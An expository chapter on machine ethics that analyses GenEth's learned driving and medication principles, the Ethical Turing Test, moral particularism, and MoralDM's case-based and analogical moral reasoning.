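The program starts from the most general principle, a single clause with every bound at its lowest possible value, which covers all the positive and negative cases. It then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative case. If the clause no longer covers every positive case, the program keeps it and adds another clause with the lowest bounds. It raises these bounds until the new clause covers no negative case but still covers at least one positive case that the earlier clauses miss. It stops when the clauses together cover every positive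 case. Whenever the ethicist enters another case, the program starts again from the most general principle.

With only Case 1 entered, the program knows three duties: collision, lane and autonomy. The differentials run from −2 to 2, so the first clause is (−2, −2, −2). The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and its mirror image is (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound by 1 excludes the mirror image, and the principle after Case 1 is:

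- autonomy ≥ −1

This is still far too general. If two actions respect the driver's autonomy equally, the differential is 0 in both directions, so the principle ranks each action above the other.

Case 2 adds (0, 2, −2) and its mirror image (0, −2, 2). An autonomy bound of −1 does nothing to exclude the new mirror image, which scores 2 on autonomy, so the program also raises the lane bound to −1. The clause is now free of negative cases, but it has lost Case 2 itself, whose autonomy differential is −2. The program therefore adds a second clause. To cover Case 2, this clause has to leave the autonomy bound at −2, and raising the lane bound to 1 excludes both mirror images. After Case 2 the principle has two clauses:

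- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1
- lane ≥ 1

Case 3 introduces speed and harm. The first clause already covers it and neither clause covers its mirror image, so the principle does not change.

The mirror image of Case 4 wrongly satisfies the first clause. It represents leaving the driver in control as the vehicle behind closes in, which respects the driver's autonomy and doesn't affect whether the car stays in its lane. GenEth adds the condition harm ≥ −3 to that clause to exclude it, and adds a third clause, collision ≥ 1, to cover taking control.

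The last two cases tighten the principle further. The mirror image of Case 5 leaves a reckless speeder in control, so the clause that protects autonomy acquires a bound on speed. The mirror image of Case 6 has a harm differential of −2, which the bound of −3 would let through, so that bound rises to −1. Both cases also need clauses of their own in favour of taking control. The published principle has five:

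1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Clause 4 favours stopping a driver from speeding, except where this would put people at greater risk, such as when the driver is on the way to hospital. Clause 5 leaves the driver in control if doing so is not appreciably worse for lane-keeping, speed or safety.

The published speed bound in clause 5 is −1, although −3 would be enough to exclude the mirror image of Case 5, whose speed differential is −4. The paper gives no reason for this choice. The tighter bound is useful, however, because with −3 the principle could rank each action above the other when a driver is only mildly over the limit.

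Anderson and Anderson prefer inductive logic programming partly because cases with agreed verdicts are scarce, and statistical methods usually need more of them. They also want a principle that people can read. A support vector machine, a statistical classifier, can capture relations that simple weights cannot, but it gives almost no explanation of its verdicts. Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree trained on the same driving cases produces a rule that is harder to follow and covers fewer new cases than the principle learned by inductive logic programming.

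Other learners combine inductive logic programming with answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can express rules with defaults and exceptions. Researchers have used this combination to learn from example cases the detailed rules that a company's code of ethics leaves out. Their applications include a chatbot and monitoring employees for breaches of the code.

### Tracing a verdict back to its cases

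After training, the principle determines the decisions, but GenEth keeps the cases. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call this arrangement *case-supported principle-based behavior*. When a system acts, a person can look up the clause that ranked the action first and the judged cases that support it, which justify the action by analogy.

If the car takes control from a driver who keeps drifting across the lane markings, it does so because of clause 1, which comes from Case 2, the weaving driver. Clause 2 comes from the bale of hay, clause 3 from the hospital trip and the person in the road, clause 4 from the reckless speeder, and clause 5 from the driver who changed lanes safely. (The paper's prose swaps the numbers of the last two clauses.) GenEth displays these links as a graph, so an ethicist who disagrees with a verdict can find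 the judgments that led to it.

The links are useful, but they can make a clause look better supported than it is. Under clause 2, the car should take control whenever doing so would better prevent a collision. The clause's only support is the bale-of-hay case, where the difference for collision is 1 and the difference for harm to people is 4. The ethicist may well have judged that case on the danger to the driver. Clause 3 also covers it, so the principle would fit all six cases without clause 2. Nothing in the training data shows that preventing damage to a car is enough by itself to justify overruling its driver.

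The links also leave out part of the reasoning. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth supports a clause by displaying the cases for which it returns true. For clause 4, it displays the reckless speeder. But the exception in clause 4 comes from the mirror image of the hospital case, which GenEth doesn't display there because the clause excludes it. To find out why the car may not always stop a speeding driver, a person would have to look under clause 3.

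The Andersons tried the arrangement in a Nao, a small humanoid robot, using the medication dilemma. An overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses this input to raise or lower the duty values of its possible actions as time passes. It then ranks the actions by the principle and carries out one of the highest-ranked.

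They also imagine a more capable robot doing rounds in an assisted living facility. A resident puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable because he is in the middle of a conversation, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, he ignores a second reminder when he would soon be in considerable pain without the medicine, and the robot fetches a nurse. The same principle produces different responses because the values have changed. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) implements the approach in both a simulated robot and a real one.

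The sorting depends on accurate values. If an overseer underestimates the harm of a missed dose, applying the principle cannot correct the error, and the clause that the robot cites afterwards will look as sound as it would if the estimate were right.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To check the principles, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In their *Ethical Turing Test*, ethicists and the system choose the better action in the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's.

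One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, overall agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

A larger problem is that 17 of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth's principles are complete and consistent, so they reproduce the training verdicts by construction. An outside ethicist's agreement on a training case confirms that the original judgment was reasonable, but only the other 11 questions test whether the principle extends to new cases.

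The headline figure combines answers on training cases and new cases. The four outside ethicists gave 44 answers on new cases and disagreed with the system 17 times in the whole test. From these totals alone, agreement on new cases could be anywhere from 61 per cent (27 of 44), if all 17 disagreements were about new cases, to 100 per cent, if they were all about training cases.

The new cases were also fairly close to the old ones, at least in the driving questions. One involved a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, and the training set already included a driver who greatly exceeds it. The other was the bale of hay case without the vehicle behind. Both involve only duties already present in the six training cases. They test whether the principle handles a change of degree or the removal of one danger, and a good similarity score might have found the relevant precedent for either. A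 harder test would include a duty absent from the training cases, such as protecting the husband in the antibiotic example.

Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system's answer on each of the 28 questions, and that all five agreed with it on 17. They take this as evidence of a consensus and expect clearer wording to remove some of the disagreement.

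The same figures also allow a less favourable reading. At most two of the five ethicists can have dissented on any question, so with 17 dissents over 11 questions, two must have dissented on six of them. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six. Unless rewording the questions would have settled these disagreements, the Andersons' view of such disagreements implies that the system should have left more than a fifth of the test questions to a person.

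## What an induced principle says about cases nobody judged

GenEth's driving principle reproduces the verdicts in its six training cases, but a car would soon meet other situations. The principle applies to any two actions that someone has scored on its five duties. The number of possible score combinations is finite, so anyone can compare the principle's ranking for every combination with what the six cases alone support.

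### Many principles fit the same cases

Judged examples are rarely consistent with only one rule. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented a method that finds every rule a program can express that is consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. These rules make up the *version space*, and each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell also discussed the method's use in a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

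*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter by the same author, illustrates the idea with a man who enjoys his water sport on some days and not on others. Six possible rules fit the records of four days. The most specific requires a sunny sky, warm air and a strong wind. The two most general require only a sunny sky or only warm air. All six rules predict that he will enjoy any sunny, warm day with a strong wind, even if it differs from the recorded days in other ways. If the day is sunny and warm but the wind is light, three rules predict that he will enjoy it and three that he won't, so a cautious program gives no answer unless the wind is strong.

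A program that answers anyway needs some further assumption. The chapter defines *inductive bias* as the smallest set of assumptions that would make a program's answers follow logically from its examples. It argues that a program without such assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new.

GenEth's bias has two parts. The first is that every clause of its principles consists of lower bounds, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. The second is a preference for generality, since the program starts from the most general principle.

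The most specific principle that fits the driving cases uses each case's differentials as bounds. It ranks one action above another only if the comparison is at least as strong on every duty as one of the six cases, so it gives exactly the a fortiori verdicts. The most general principle that fits ranks the first action above the second unless the comparison is at least as weak on every duty as the mirror image of a case. Both reproduce all six verdicts, and so do a huge number of principles between them. These principles all agree only where an a fortiori verdict exists, and everywhere else the answer depends on which one the program happens to choose.

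### Counting the combinations

The training cases fix the range of each differential. Collision, speed and harm run from −4 to 4 (nine values each), while lane and autonomy run from −2 to 2 (five values each). This gives 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations, each comparing a first action with a second. The counts below come from applying the published clauses to every combination, not from Anderson and Anderson.

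The first three clauses each favour an action that does better by at least 1 on lane, collision or harm. Clause 4 favours one that does better by at least 1 on speed and is no more than 1 worse on harm. Clause 5 favours an action that is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

It is easiest to start with the combinations that satisfy none of the clauses. Lane, collision and harm must all be 0 or below, or one of the first three clauses would hold. Whether the last two fail depends on harm:

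- If harm is −2 or lower, both fail. Three values of harm, three of lane, five of autonomy and nine of speed give 405 combinations.
- If harm is −1 or 0, clause 4 fails only when speed is 0 or below. That leaves 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations of lane, autonomy and speed. Clause 5 holds for 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 of these and fails for 59, which makes 118 for the two values of harm.

Each of these 523 combinations can occur with five values of collision, so the principle does not rank the first action above the second in 2,615 combinations. It does in the other 15,610. Swapping the actions gives another 2,615 combinations in which it does not rank the second above the first. No combination belongs to both groups, so the principle strictly prefers one action in 5,230 combinations and ranks each action above the other in the remaining 12,995.

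The a fortiori verdicts can be counted in a similar way. For each value of collision from 0 to 4, 329 combinations of values for the other duties are at least as high as one of the six cases on every one of those duties. That makes 1,645 verdicts, or 3,290 with their mirror images.

| Principle that fits the six cases | Ranks first action above second | Strict preference | True both ways | False both ways |
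| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most specific | 1,645 | 3,290 | 0 | 14,935 |
| GenEth's published principle | 15,610 | 5,230 | 12,995 | 0 |
| Most general | 16,580 | 3,290 | 14,935 | 0 |

GenEth's principle is therefore nearly the most general one that fits the cases. It adds 1,940 strict preferences to the 3,290 that follow from the cases, which raises the share of combinations with a definite answer from 18 to 29 per cent. In a hybrid system that tried the a fortiori test first, only the 14,935 combinations that the test left unsettled would go to the principle, which would strictly prefer one action in 13 per cent of them.

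The principle would return a tie in the remaining 87 per cent. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle that is true for all pairs of actions as one on which all actions are equally preferable, so "true both ways" means that neither action is worse. On that reading, the principle covers every case. If a case counts as covered only when one action is preferable to the other, coverage falls to 29 per cent.

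An ethicist who calls two actions equally good has compared them and found that the choice does not matter. Most of GenEth's ties arise instead because no training case made the program raise a bound. The principle GenEth learned from the first driving case alone also had this flaw. In a similar example with a single duty, Anderson and Anderson call this an inconsistency and raise the bound from −1 to 1 to remove it. By that standard, many of the driving ties indicate that the principle is unfinished.

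Some of the principle's verdicts are wrong on any moral view that accepts the five duties. In 158 combinations, one action does better on at least one duty and worse on none, yet the principle returns a tie. For example, if one action avoids the worst kind of collision and the two are otherwise equal, clause 2 favours that action. But clause 5 has no bound on collision, so it favours the other action too, and the result is a tie.

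The combinations are not equally likely, and some may never arise on a road. In all six cases, for instance, taking control lowers the score for autonomy by 2. Among the 3,645 combinations with that feature, the cases settle 760 (21 per cent) and the principle settles 1,070 (29 per cent), much the same shares as before. Neither share is an estimate of how often a real car would lack a preference, because a few common combinations could account for nearly all driving.

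### A useful verdict and a dangerous tie

Some of the 1,940 additional preferences look like real gains. Suppose a passenger urgently needs a hospital and the driver is keeping to the speed limit. The car could take control and drive far above the limit. Taking control scores (0, 0, −2, −4, 2) relative to leaving the driver in control, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. The harm score of 2 assumes that the passenger's gain outweighs any danger from speeding.

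No training case settles this a fortiori. In the original hospital case, the driver was already speeding, so respecting his autonomy and protecting the passenger pointed to the same action. In the case of the person in the road, nobody needed to speed. Clause 3 now ranks taking control first, and no clause supports the reverse, so preventing harm takes priority. The principle combines two separate judgments: that preventing harm can justify speeding, and that it can justify overruling a driver.

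This is a reasonable extension, but it does not follow from the six verdicts. The difference in speed is twice as large as in the hospital case, and an ethicist might object to a car that takes control to break the limit. Another principle of the same form could fit all six cases and leave the driver in control. Likewise, 1,780 of the 1,940 additional preferences do not follow from the six verdicts. In the other 160, the preferred action is at least as good on every duty, so no principle made of lower bounds could reverse the ranking.

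A case that differs only slightly from the training cases can produce a much worse result. A driver leaves her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and if the system took control, it would steer the car back into the lane and into the pedestrian. Compared with leaving the driver in control, taking control scores (0, 2, −2, 0, −4), which is better for lane-keeping, worse for autonomy and as bad as possible for harm. Clause 1 favours taking control because the lane differential is at least 1. Clause 3 favours leaving the driver in control because this prevents harm. The principle therefore returns a tie, and a system that picks any of the highest-ranked actions may hit the pedestrian.

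The error comes from bounds missing from clause 1. The clause's only source is the case of a driver who weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, where harm is 0 whatever the car does. No training case sets lane-keeping against harm, so the program never had to raise the clause's harm bound from −4. Even the case of the driver who changes lanes to avoid an object does not set the two against each other, because Anderson and Anderson score both actions at −1 for lane-keeping, a difference of 0.

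Treating such results as ties creates another problem when there are more than two options. According to Anderson and Anderson, a principle can define a transitive relation that ranks actions, with equal preference within each rank. The driving principle does not define such a relation. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the three manoeuvres are equal on the other duties.

| Manoeuvre | Lane | Harm |
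| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the lane and hit the pedestrian | 1 | −2 |
| Cross the line but pass dangerously close | 0 | −1 |
| Cross the line and pass at a safe distance | 0 | 1 |

The principle ranks the safe pass above the close one, as it should. But hitting the pedestrian ties with both, because clause 1 favours the collision over each pass and clause 3 favours each pass over the collision. These ties can't mean equal preference, because the two passes would then be equally good too. A program that looked for actions with nothing ranked strictly above them would return both the safe pass and the collision.

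An a fortiori test would give no verdict on the original choice between taking control and leaving the driver alone, so a hybrid system could detect that the judged cases don't settle it. If the system then passed the choice to GenEth's principle, it would get a tie instead, which looks like permission to do either.

### The patient who does not respond

The scores at least include the danger to the pedestrian. A principle cannot respond to a consideration that nobody has recorded, and GenEth's medication dilemma contains an example.

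After three of the four medication cases, GenEth's principle weighed only harm, benefit and autonomy. Anderson and Anderson report that it gave responses equivalent to those of MedEthEx's principle.

In the fourth case, the patient does not respond at all. With only three duties available, notifying scores 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy relative to not notifying. The case of the patient who had refused a little extra comfort has the same numbers but the opposite verdict.

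In this case, the three-duty principle ranks keeping quiet, the wrong action, strictly above notifying. One clause supports keeping quiet, and none supports notifying because the benefit differential of 2 falls short of the required 3 and no harm is at stake. The a fortiori test would also select keeping quiet, since the scores exactly match those of a judged case.

GenEth detected the problem only because an ethicist had entered the opposite verdict. Adding the duty to maximise interaction removed the contradiction, because comparing notifying with not notifying now gives (0, 2, −2, 2), where the last value is for interaction.

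The two verdicts left no principle that fitted all the cases, a result known as an empty version space. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes this as a sign that either the examples contain an error or the program cannot express the correct rule. A program can detect the problem only if it has an independent verdict on the case. A robot at a bedside has only the scores, so it would have kept quiet and recorded its decision as well supported.

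GenEth has some advantage here over an ordinary classifier, which might have treated the contradictory verdict as noise. GenEth's dialogue turned the disagreement into a new duty that would also apply to later patients. But the ethicist supplied both the objection and the missing consideration, so the example is weak evidence that an induced principle can extend to new kinds of case without human help.

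### Features that change direction

Even a complete list of duties might not be enough. GenEth assumes that each duty always counts in the same direction, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral reasons must work this way. He is a leading defender of *moral particularism*, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles.

Dancy's main argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, starts from the *holism of reasons*, the view that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, an action's being illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason in favour for someone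 protesting against an intrusive law. Dancy thinks moral reasons probably behave like other reasons.

Lower bounds cannot express such a reversal, because a pair of actions that satisfies a clause still satisfies it when any differential is raised. Suppose a patient has told everyone that he will keep a day of silence for religious reasons, and he does not answer the robot's reminder about a medicine of small benefit. His silence is a reason to leave him alone. But if the robot gives notifying the usual score for interaction, then under the principle, his silence counts as a reason to fetch somebody.

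Subtracting scores makes the problem harder to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes reasons from the conditions that affect them. A *defeater* removes a reason's force, as when a funny remark is also offensive. An *enabler* allows a consideration to be a reason, as when an audience will appreciate the joke. Many such conditions are the same whichever action a machine takes. A driver is equally drunk whether or not the car takes control, so any score for drunkenness cancels out of the comparison. The only way to account for drunkenness is to adjust the score for another duty, such as autonomy, before applying the principle.

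The objection applies to the 3,290 a fortiori verdicts as well as GenEth's extrapolations, because both assume that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. If particularists are right about one of the duties, a situation that looks stronger than a precedent on every duty may be weaker.

*Generalists*, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that a reason can vary in a regular way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing in self-defence, which is a counterexample to "killing is wrong". A generalist can write this exception into the principle. The robot's designers could do the same by replacing "maximise interaction" with a duty to respond to unexplained silence. The day of silence would then score 0, and ordinary lower bounds would work again.

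This reply succeeds logically, because holism alone does not rule out writing down how reasons vary. Its practical value depends on whether the list of conditions is finite. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, attributes to particularists the claim that no finite statement can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason. They make a similar claim about how the reasons in a situation combine, which is what GenEth's clauses state in finite form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berker argues against the particularists that without some finite rule of combination, it is hard to explain what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of an action.

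Other generalists argue that some people judge new cases reliably, and that they could not do so unless a limited number of considerations and conditions interacted in regular ways. Critics answer that moral wisdom may be a skill that works in a wide range of circumstances but still fails in completely new ones. If so, even a principle that captured the skill perfectly would fail in those cases too.

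The abstract of Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* describes a middle position, a weak particularism on which some considerations always count in the same direction while others vary. A designer who adopted it would need to find out which duties have a fixed direction. Serious harm to a pedestrian is a good candidate, unlike interaction.

Richard Holton suggests, in a proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, that a sound moral principle contains an implicit "that's it" clause. For example, an action is wrong if it is a lie and, given the facts, no other principle overrides the one against lying. GenEth's principle similarly needs its listed duties to cover everything that matters. The robot can check every bound in the principle but not whether the list of duties is complete, and the list was incomplete for the unresponsive patient.

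Particularists also argue that relying on principles leads people to force complex situations into familiar categories. The robot's original description of the unresponsive patient does this by giving his silence the same autonomy score as a refusal. The same encyclopedia entry, however, cites research suggesting that rules often outperform expert judgment in other domains. That is a reason not to dismiss principles, but studies of prediction can check both methods against what later happened, while for a new moral dilemma the only available standard may be the experts' own judgment.

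### Provisional verdicts and the next question

Anderson and Anderson call GenEth's verdicts on untested cases provisional. They say that its principle for driving omits some behaviour expected of such a system and some possible interactions, and they expect that more cases would refine it. The tie over the pedestrian is an example of the gaps they acknowledge, and GenEth could correct it.

Adding the pedestrian case with the verdict "leave control" would force the program to change clause 1. A harm bound of −3 would be enough to exclude the wrong ranking, but the principle would still return a tie if steering back into the lane caused a smaller harm, with a differential of −2. The ethicist would have to notice that gap too and enter another case.

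GenEth's prompts for missing combinations of duties help here, and *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* suggests how to make them more efficient. The most useful question is about a case that half of the remaining rules would decide one way and half the other, because either answer eliminates half of them. If every question splits the rules evenly, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but such a case can't always be found.

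Extreme cases are useful for a similar reason. Suppose an ethicist agrees that the largest possible difference in harm outweighs the largest possible differences on the other four duties combined. A car should then save somebody from serious harm even if it has to overrule the driver, leave the lane, speed and wreck itself. As a training case, the judgment is (−4, −2, −2, −4, 4). It would settle 3,240 further combinations a fortiori, including the pedestrian case, which is almost as many as the six published cases settle together. To exclude its mirror image, GenEth would have to add harm bounds to clauses 1 and 2.

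Calling a verdict provisional protects nobody if the machine acts on it as it would on any other. The system could record whether each verdict follows a fortiori from a case, depends on the program's choice of principle, or is a tie. A medication robot could refer ties to a person. A car has no time to do that, but its designers could search for ties before it goes on the road. Anderson and Anderson mention another label, a probability for each clause that might reflect how large a majority of ethicists supported its training cases. That probability would measure agreement only about the training cases, so a unanimous verdict on the weaving driver would not make clause 1 more reliable in the pedestrian case.

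These labels work only for situations the scores describe adequately. Before the ethicist's objection, the unresponsive patient's case would have received the most reassuring label, because its scores were identical to those of a case people had already judged.

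## Merging similar cases: MoralDM and analogical generalization

GenEth reduces every judged case to a few duty scores before learning from it. A program can also generalize beyond single precedents by merging several similar cases into one description, called an *analogical generalization*, which keeps what they share and gives less weight to what is peculiar to each. The program compares new situations with this description as it would with a stored case, so nobody has to turn it into an if-then principle.

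A research group at Northwestern University tried merging similar cases on moral dilemmas while extending MoralDM, a hybrid program. The original MoralDM compared each dilemma with individual solved cases, without merging them, and also consulted written principles.

### Rules and precedents side by side

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a program built to reproduce the choices people make in psychology experiments, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the participants' choices. MoralDM always both applies its written principles and compares the new case with earlier ones. If only one method produces an answer, MoralDM uses that answer. If the two disagree, it uses the answer from the principles, and if neither produces an answer, it gives no verdict.

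The principle MoralDM applies depends on whether a dilemma involves a *sacred value*, one that people refuse to trade off against other goods. If it doesn't, MoralDM chooses the option with the best total outcome. If it does, MoralDM chooses the option that violates no sacred value, unless the outcomes differ by an order of magnitude, in which case it still chooses the option with the best total outcome.

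In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it. MoralDM scores diverting the convoy at 900 and doing nothing at −900. Because lives are a sacred value, it treats the two scores as close and selects doing nothing.

The published formula doesn't produce this result. It defines two utilities A and B as close when |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k lies between 0 and 1 and rises when a sacred value is involved. The two scores are 1,800 apart and the larger magnitude is 900, so no permitted k makes them close. Dehghani and colleagues report that the scores are close at k = 1, so either the program computes something slightly different or the example contains a mistake.

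The other part of MoralDM relies on *structure mapping*, a theory that people draw analogies more by matching relations than by matching surface details. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that implements this theory. Given a solved case and a new dilemma, SME pairs their elements one to one, giving priority to pairings that preserve whole systems of relations, such as one event causing another. It then projects unmatched statements from the solved case onto the dilemma. These projections, called *candidate inferences*, can include the verdict.

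For the convoy, MoralDM can use a solved case about road safety, in which moving funds from one area to another would save 200 lives a year and lose 50. The stored verdict is to leave the funds alone. SME pairs inaction in one case with inaction in the other, so the verdict suggests inaction for the convoy too. MoralDM accepts this only if the similarity score passes a threshold and the outcomes are equally close or far apart in both cases. It repeats the comparison for every stored case and picks the option with the most support.

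MoralDM agreed with the participants on all eight dilemmas from two psychology studies. Analogy failed on three of them, once because the library was still empty and twice because no stored case had a similar causal structure. The principles answered all three correctly. On a set of twelve dilemmas, however, the principles got only eight right, while MoralDM and analogy alone each got eleven. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for instance, the program had no rule for recognizing that the land was a sacred value for Israelis. Analogy filled three such gaps, using cases such as one in which a nature preserve was sacred.

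These experiments tested missing answers much more than disagreements between analogy and principles. The group reports only one such disagreement, in a companion paper by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, *MoralDM* (2008), where analogy gave the wrong choice in one of four scenarios and the principles gave the right one. One success is weak evidence for always preferring the principles. Lerner (2013) argues against that default in human moral thinking, citing research in which people often endorse false universal statements such as "all ducks lay eggs".

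MoralDM can also store its own decisions as cases, so decisions made from principles can supply the first cases in an empty library. But a later analogy to one of those cases repeats the principle's verdict and looks like independent support for it. In the experiment with eight dilemmas, Dehghani and colleagues stored only correct decisions, but outside an experiment there may be nobody to check whether a decision is correct before it is stored.

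The group tested the analogical part alone with all 254 libraries they could make from one to seven of the eight solved dilemmas. With larger libraries, the program gave more correct answers and failed to answer less often, but its share of wrong answers did not fall. That share rose from 18 to 25 per cent, though the increase was not statistically significant.

### How SAGE merges cases

Comparing a dilemma with every stored case is impractical in a library the size of a person's memory, so the group uses MAC/FAC, the retrieval program described earlier. Its first stage takes the dot product of vectors that record the types of things and relations in each case. Its second stage then runs SME on the few best candidates.

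The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) merges similar cases. When a case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar case or generalization in the library. If the similarity score is above a threshold, SAGE merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new case separately, and a later case may still merge with it.

Merging replaces the particular people and objects with abstract placeholders. Each fact then gets a probability, the share of merged cases that contain it, and facts below a chosen cutoff are left out of later comparisons. Here is an invented example with three refusals that the medication robot might have stored.

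| Fact | Tablet | Ointment | Eye drops | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The benefit is small | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The patient clearly refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The right choice is not to notify | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| It is evening | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| The medicine is a tablet | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |

The group's later work used a cutoff of 0.6, which would drop the tablet but keep the evening. If a fourth refusal happened in the morning, the evening would fall to one half and be dropped too.

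Blass and Forbus describe these generalizations as pseudo-rules. Like an induced principle, they refer to no particular case, but they apply more loosely. An action has to meet every bound in one of GenEth's clauses, whereas a new situation can match a generalization even if it lacks some of the generalization's facts.

Like an induced principle, a generalization cannot include a consideration that was missing from all its cases. If the three stored refusals contain no fact about risk to other people, the robot may find no contradiction and copy "do not notify" to the case of the antibiotic that would protect the patient's husband. If all three explicitly recorded that nobody else was at risk, that fact would have probability 1 in the generalization, and a check for contradictions could reject the match.

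### Eight scenarios in confusable pairs

In 2015, Blass and Forbus tested whether merging helps. They used eight trolley-like scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich's study *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, arranged in four pairs like the two restaurant bombs. Only one scenario in each pair is acceptable under the *principle of double effect*, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using harm as the means. Each scenario therefore has the same verdict as three others and the opposite verdict from four, including the nearly identical one it is paired with.

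The researchers had more dilemmas available but left them out, because the right answer was always to do nothing and a program could have scored well by chance.

In this version of MoralDM, the written rules prepare the case description by working out, for example, how many people each option affects, whether it is an action or an omission, and whether one harm is the means of preventing another. The rules no longer give verdicts, which the system now reaches by analogy alone.

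For each of the eight scenarios, the program trained on every non-empty subset of the other seven. This gave 127 subsets per scenario, or 1,016 trials in each of four conditions. Every training case included the right choice and a justification for it. If the consistency check rejected every match from a retrieval, the program retrieved once more without the rejected cases.

| What the program searched | Answers with 5 to 7 training cases | Trials needing a second retrieval | Consistency checks as the library grew |
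| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalizations only | Same as exhaustive matching | 25% | No significant increase |
| Generalizations and single cases | Fewer | 25% | Increased |
| Single cases only | Fewer | 35% | Increased |
| Every case, exhaustively | Most | Not applicable | One for each training case |

The three conditions that used MAC/FAC did about equally well with one to four training cases and differed only when there were more. With all seven other scenarios available, every condition except the one using single cases gave the right answer every time.

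The consistency check kept the program from giving a wrong answer in any condition. The program either found the right verdict or returned nothing, so the accuracy that Blass and Forbus report is the share of cases it answered. Merging let the program answer more often and with less searching, but it could not have improved the quality of the answers.

The 2008 version had a narrower check, which rejected an analogy if the outcomes were close in one case and far apart in the other, but it did not catch every wrong answer. Blass and Forbus report that exhaustive matching with the new check and the new preparatory rules significantly outperformed the old version for libraries of up to six cases. They say both experiments used the same eight scenarios, but the 2008 paper draws its eight from two studies and theirs come from one, so the comparison may be less exact than it looks.

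They attribute the benefit of merging to the loss of surface details. When a bomb case merges with a trolley case, the bomb and the trolley count for less and the shared causal structure remains, so fewer details can mislead MAC/FAC. Consistent with this, adding cases with the opposite verdict slightly reduced coverage in the two conditions that searched single cases, but had no significant effect when the program searched only generalizations.

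The evidence is narrow, and Blass and Forbus call it preliminary. The trials reuse the same eight scenarios, which all concern one moral principle, so the large number of trials gives little reason to expect the same result on other dilemmas.

Blass and Forbus add that the program followed double effect without anyone giving it the principle explicitly. This is true, but a hand-written rule had already marked whether the harm was a means, and the justification in each training case repeated that fact. The program did not have to pick out the distinction between means and side effects from all the other things that might matter.

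The scenarios also could not have shown that double effect was the right principle. As Dehghani and colleagues summarise it, Waldmann and Dieterich's alternative explanation of people's intuitions is that people care more about outcomes when they intervene on the source of the harm, such as the bomb, than when they intervene on a potential victim. In the restaurant scenario, throwing the bomb is acceptable under both accounts and throwing the guest is not. A scenario in which the two accounts gave different verdicts would have been a much harder test of the program, since its hand-written rules encode only one of them.

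A hybrid system would use its written principles in the trials where this program returned nothing. The experiment did not test this, so it does not show whether the 2008 principles would have given correct answers in those trials.

### From trolley problems to court cases

The group later applied SAGE to real court cases, which have much less in common with one another than trolley problems do. In *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022), Blass and Forbus used Illinois cases on trespass, assault and battery. They found no usable similarity threshold for trespass. At 0.1, only 3 of the 29 cases in which a court had found a trespass merged. At 0.01, more of them merged, but the generalizations were poor.

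Two of the cases show what went wrong. In one, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's parking lot at night and dies after hitting a chain. In the other, a landowner's neighbour destroys a fence between their properties, and the landowner's father later dies. The trespasser is the plaintiff in the first case and the defendant in the second, but SME paired the two plaintiffs because both own something and both cases contain a death. A generalization built on that pairing contains nothing useful about trespass.

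The repair hides the verdict of each new case before merging. SAGE merges the case with a stored one only if the analogy between them would have predicted the hidden verdict. With this test, four of the nine trespass generalizations contained every fact the law requires, compared with none of the five generalizations formed without it. The repair did not change the number of correct generalizations for assault or battery, where the descriptions already labelled threats and touching more directly.

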